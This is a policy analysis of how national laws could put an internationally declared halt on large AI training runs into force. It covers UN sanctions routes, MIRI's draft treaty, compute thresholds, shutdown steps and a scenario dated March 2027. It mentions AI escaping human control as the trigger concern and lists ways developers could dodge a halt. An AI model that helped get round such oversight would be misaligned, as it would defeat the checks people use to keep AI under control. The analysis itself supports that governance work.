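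The subject came up again on 24 November 2026, in an open debate on conflict resolution and technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and a multilateral framework for managing risk, with independent oversight. He looked to the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance to build cooperation on these measures, but neither body can adopt a binding decision under Article 25.

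### If another body declared the halt

Governments that expected a veto might create their own body by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would create one with a Director-General and an Executive Council. The council would hear one party's complaint about another, ask technical staff for more evidence, and recommend a solution. If it found a violation, it could reprimand the offender or take action to prevent dangerous AI activities. The draft borrows much of this from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

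A declaration by such a body would not trigger any of the laws that carry out Security Council decisions, because of how they are worded. The American President can use section 5 only when the Security Council has called for measures. The Canadian power depends on Article 41, while the Australian power and the duty in China's Foreign Relations Law depend on Chapter VII. The automatic formulas in British and Swiss law follow only the UN's lists.

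Britain comes closest to an exception, because ministers can also make sanctions regulations to comply with other international agreements. But section 8, the provision that would allow a ban on training, applies only to UN obligations. For a separate treaty, ministers would have the ordinary tools, such as trade bans and asset freezes. The EU can also impose sanctions without the UN, under the same limits in Article 215, and the Swiss government could then copy them. These powers would help against a foreign developer that ignored the halt but would do very little about a domestic one.

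The draft treaty's Executive Council could take a dispute to the Security Council, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows its own executive council to do. This has worked once, in September 2013, when the convention's council set a timetable for destroying Syria's chemical weapons and the Security Council ordered Syria to follow it the same day, in Resolution 2118. A similar resolution could make a halt declared by a treaty body binding on UN members, which might then trigger national sanctions laws. But Russia, Syria's ally, had helped negotiate the Syrian plan and voted for the resolution. Any of the five permanent members could veto a resolution on an AI halt.

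## What a standing law for an AI halt would have to contain

Existing sanctions laws would mostly not cover an AI halt, so governments that wanted one would need a new statute. Nobody appears to have published a domestic law that would automatically stop AI training after an international declaration, but several treaty drafts and one American bill contain some of the provisions it would need.

### What the drafts contain

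The fullest draft is still *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which appeared again in conference proceedings in July 2026. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably cause human extinction if built with present methods.

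The draft's limits would apply as soon as the agreement took effect, without a declaration. They depend on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, used to train a model. Above 10²² FLOP, a developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft would ban training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times that much to train.

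Two provisions of MIRI's draft come closer to a declared halt. Its technical body could order a pause in one training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour. Its Director-General could also change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) confirms that either could veto the technical body's decisions.

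The draft covers domestic law only briefly. It would require each country to forbid such training by anyone in its jurisdiction and to empower an agency to punish restricted research, passing new statutes if necessary. It leaves each country to work out how a pause order would bind a company, which is the step that usually delays UN sanctions.

In *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, the Existential Risk Observatory, another non-profit, calls for a treaty under which countries would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI comes too close to escaping human control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) defines the trigger more exactly. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and audit every model above it. If they found an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that the model's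 development paused. The paper's list of provisions leaves enforcement to the states and has no rule for disagreements between institutes.

Proposals differ even on how large a model must be to be regulated. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets the threshold for its global moratorium at 10²¹ FLOP. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the campaign group PauseAI chose 10²⁵, ten thousand times higher.

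Developers have begun to propose thresholds too. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI asked the industry to agree on capability limits that nobody would cross without adequate safeguards. The first test would be whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested measuring models partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately they predict the next piece of text. A government could use such a measure to trigger a halt, but only if someone other than the developer measured it.

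In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). His office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* lists prison terms of up to 20 years for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill would make international agreements a goal of American policy, but its pauses and prohibitions are in the text of the bill, so they apparently would not depend on other countries acting first.

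### The nearest instruments in force

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. It can ask a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to models on the European market. The Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, so the Commission could probably keep a dangerous model out of Europe but not stop a company from training it.

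The White House accord that six American technology companies signed in September 2026 is weaker and imposes no legal obligations on them. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The word "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly.

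### Three ways to start a halt

A Security Council resolution would have the strongest legal basis and could support regulations under the broader British, Canadian and Australian powers, but any permanent member could veto it.

A treaty body could act faster than the Security Council and on technical evidence, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and domestic laws would have to name it. Its independence would depend on its voting rule. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could each cancel a pause order, so there would be two vetoes instead of the Council's five. The conditional treaty appears to give no government a veto over the institutes' findings, and relies instead on the quality of their tests.

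A snapback rule would let a veto bring about a halt instead of blocking one. Governments would agree to the halt in advance and suspend it. Any member could then give notice, and the halt would begin at a fixed hour unless the countries that wanted to continue training won a vote to keep it lawful. The snapback procedure for Iran sanctions took 30 days, which is much too long here because a developer could use the notice period to finish its training run. Three days would be more sensible.

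The greater difficulty is that one government could stop everyone else's industry with only an allegation. The permanent members accepted the Iran clause when Iran was the only country that stood to come under sanctions. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to give the other the same power over its own companies.

A combination might be easier to accept. The technical body could order a halt at once, which would lapse after 30 days unless the members voted to continue it or agreed to end it sooner. Neither large country alone could then cancel a halt immediately or keep the other's data centres idle for years.

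### Proof of the declaration

When the Iran sanctions returned, a notice from UN staff in effect settled whether banks had to obey them. Hong Kong's regulations depend on an instruction that outsiders cannot see. An AI statute should depend on a numbered public notice, and should name the office that issues it and the website where it appears. The notice should give the hour in Greenwich time. UN committee notices sometimes give only a date, which is too imprecise when a company has a training run in progress.

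A forged notice could cause large losses, so the office should also confirm each notice to every registered operator through a second channel. Courts could then treat the notice as conclusive proof that the body had made the declaration, but not that it had good reasons for making it.

### The prohibited act

A law for an AI halt could use a training threshold the way an asset freeze uses a list of names. The statute would forbid anyone to begin or continue a training run above the limit in the current declaration, and any change to that limit would change domestic law.

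The Swiss accepted in advance any groups later added to the UN's al-Qaida list. A careful parliament would accept less. For example, it could let the international body set the threshold anywhere between 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP and require a new vote for anything outside that range. Scholefield and colleagues cite proposals to revise thresholds yearly or even every couple of months, faster than most legislatures could manage, because better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with less computing.

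The law would also have to define training carefully. MIRI's draft includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adjust a model after its main training, and sets a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for them. Without such a rule, a developer could avoid the limit by describing a new model as an update to an old one.

The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training methods. Those restrictions belong in a separate law, if anywhere, because a ban on running machines is much easier to defend than a ban on publishing ideas. American courts have never settled whether the government may classify privately developed nuclear knowledge from the moment someone thinks of it.

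### Who is bound

Sanctions apply to everyone, but large-scale training requires equipment that few people own, so officials could know beforehand whom to contact. MIRI's draft would require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be moved into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running constantly at full speed would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

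A domestic law could start with a register of such clusters, compiled from compulsory declarations and checked against chip makers' sales records. The general ban would still apply to everybody, registered or not. Cloud companies would have to know which customers were training large models, much as banks have to know who their customers are.

The law should also cover what domestic companies do abroad, as British sanctions do. MIRI's researchers give the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. A rule that covered only chips on national soil would not apply to any of the people involved. But the law should define whom it covers by what they do. The Dutch government lost its case over Iranian students because it used nationality instead.

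### Stopping safely

A ban on new runs can take effect at the declared hour. A run in progress needs a few hours, because the operator has to save the model's current state, known as a checkpoint, and shut down many thousands of machines in order. Resolution 2231 left governments to improvise a wind-down period for Iranian contracts, but an AI statute could set the steps in advance:

- within one hour, stop launching new runs;
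- within twelve hours, save a final checkpoint and end any run above the threshold;
- within a day, report where the checkpoints are, and neither copy them abroad nor resume training from them;
- until inspectors arrive, keep the machine logs.

Operators could keep using their chips to run existing models for customers if officials could distinguish that work from training. MIRI's draft would require chips to be switched off where nobody can tell the difference.

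Some training should continue under licence, such as for safety tests and for medical or self-driving systems. The draft allows its technical body to exempt all of these. National officials should issue the licences unless the international body objects within a few days, because requiring its approval could leave applicants stuck, as it has in the Iran committee. General exemptions agreed internationally should also take effect automatically in domestic law. Otherwise companies could wait for months, as aid groups did after Resolution 2664.

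A cloud provider that cuts off a customer in good faith needs protection from lawsuits, as banks have under British and American sanctions laws.

### Penalties, courts and expiry

Parliament should set the penalties before any halt is declared, since many EU states were late in setting theirs. Wilful evasion may deserve prison, but proving it takes years. Daily fines could begin at once and should reflect the value of the model. A Lithuanian exporter was fined €800 for an unlicensed chemical shipment, which would be too little to deter an AI company.

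A statute for AI that spelled out the halt and the powers of search could avoid the objection that defeated the Treasury in *Ahmed*. It would also avoid the worst feature of the asset-freeze cases, because imposing a general halt would not require accusing anyone.

Developers would still have legitimate complaints, for example that a run was below the threshold or that officials had unreasonably refused a licence. A court should hear these complaints within days, and the run should stay stopped in the meantime.

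Judges might also ask why the international body had declared the halt, and the EU courts might want at least one proved reason, as they do for an asset freeze. MIRI's draft treaty would keep the details of model tests secret by default. If a treaty's orders are to survive in court, it should let judges see those details in confidence.

The domestic ban should end when the declaration does. It should not lapse earlier, as Hong Kong's sanctions on the Central African Republic did, or outlast the declaration, as a British ban on goods can. Sweden's decree is a good model for parliamentary control. The halt would apply at once but lapse unless parliament approved it within, say, two months. A legislature could still withdraw at any time, but Australia's rule that a later Act can override UN regulations only in express terms would at least force it to do so openly.

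### One declaration on a Friday evening

Suppose a treaty body declares a halt to all training above 10²⁴ FLOP at 6 p.m. in New York on Friday 5 March 2027. It is then 3 p.m. in California, midnight in Brussels and 7 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing.

The table applies the lags of past UN measures to this declaration. The last column shows how much training a cluster of 100,000 H100s, running at a third of its theoretical speed, could do before the ban became binding on its owner. At that speed, the cluster would pass the threshold in about eight and a half hours.

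| Legal route | Precedent for the lag | Ban takes effect | Training possible meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic adoption | UN names in Britain and Switzerland | Friday 5 March, 6 p.m. | none, apart from the shutdown period |
| Enabling power, order already drafted | Iran sanctions in Britain, about 3 days | Monday 8 March | 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Enabling power, quick drafting | Rwanda embargo in the United States, 9 days | Sunday 14 March | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
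| Enabling power, new regime | Haiti sanctions in Britain, 68 days | Wednesday 12 May | 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| EU, change to an existing annex | Al-Qaida name, 6 days | Thursday 11 March | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| EU, new legal text | Aid exemption, 67 days | Tuesday 11 May | 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| State that rejects the declaration | Iran sanctions in China | no date | no limit |

Under automatic adoption, the halt takes effect without a minister's signature. The operators' duty officers receive the notice on Friday, save their checkpoints and stop. Officials spend the weekend checking power use and visiting the largest sites.

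Under an enabling power, companies would know about the ban before it applied to them, just as a financier can read his name on the UN's website before his assets are frozen. Some would stop voluntarily, but another might rush to finish its training run or copy its checkpoint to a data centre in a country outside the treaty. Copying a ten-terabyte file takes a little over two hours on a ten-gigabit connection. A government could remove most of the delay between the international decision and the domestic ban by keeping a signed order ready, with only the date and threshold to fill in.

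The EU's six-day figure applies only if the EU has already passed a regulation on AI halts and the Commission just has to amend an annex. Without such a regulation, even 67 days looks optimistic, because the treaty clause that might support one requires unanimity. Sweden could use its decree in the meantime only if the Security Council had made or recommended the declaration, which it has not in this example.

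Training continues in any state that rejects the declaration. MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so every government has an interest in whether the others halt. It seems better for the statute to make parliament vote on whether to continue the halt, with the inspectors' findings in front of it, than to end the halt automatically if a named country has not stopped within 30 days. An automatic end would make the statute easier to pass, but it would also let a named country end everyone's halt by doing nothing.

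Governments could also restrict hardware. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by members of a research group, proposes a "hardwired pause", in which manufacturers would switch from making chips that can train new frontier models to making chips that can only run approved ones. Only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, so a few governments could enforce this even against an unwilling country. But it would take effect only as older chips wore out or went out of service, so it would do nothing on the Friday evening.

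### The case against automatic effect

False alarms are the most serious objection. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers regard AI model testing as an immature science. Small changes to a test's wording can significantly alter the result. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A law that stopped training after every such result would do so often, and companies and governments would soon look for ways around it.

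Better triggers would help prevent false alarms. Righetti suggests designing tests that would persuade sceptical policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether a model enables non-experts to do something dangerous. But such a trial would take too long to be useful in an emergency. A shorter automatic halt is more practical, because it gives people time to check the evidence while the machines are stopped.

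The cost of a wrong halt depends mainly on its length. At MIRI's prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, so leaving them idle for a week would waste about $15 million if the chips last four years. This estimate leaves out staff, electricity and delayed products, but also the income from running existing models, which would offset some of the loss. For a company that halts alone, falling behind competitors is a bigger loss. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and, according to A News, cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. A halt that bound all the leading developers would reduce that disadvantage, though it would return if a country refused to join. A year-long halt would cost far more, and automatic law is a poor way to impose one.

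The democratic objection is harder to answer. When Britain automatically adopts a name from the UN sanctions list, it restricts one person, but an automatic AI halt could let a foreign body close part of a national industry overnight, and voters could not remove the people responsible. Supporters can reply that parliament would have approved the threshold range, the penalties and the time limit in advance, which is more than it usually does before a UN freeze. This is a good reply for a hold of a few weeks on the largest training runs, but it does not justify letting the same body extend the halt indefinitely or widen it to ordinary research without a vote at home.

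Some campaigners oppose waiting for a trigger. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a trigger that depends on test results might come too late. A permanent ban would avoid this problem, but governments would have to accept all of its drawbacks before they agree on the danger. Like a triggered halt, it would need a definition of training, a register, penalties and courts. A parliament could pass those parts first while it continues to debate the trigger.
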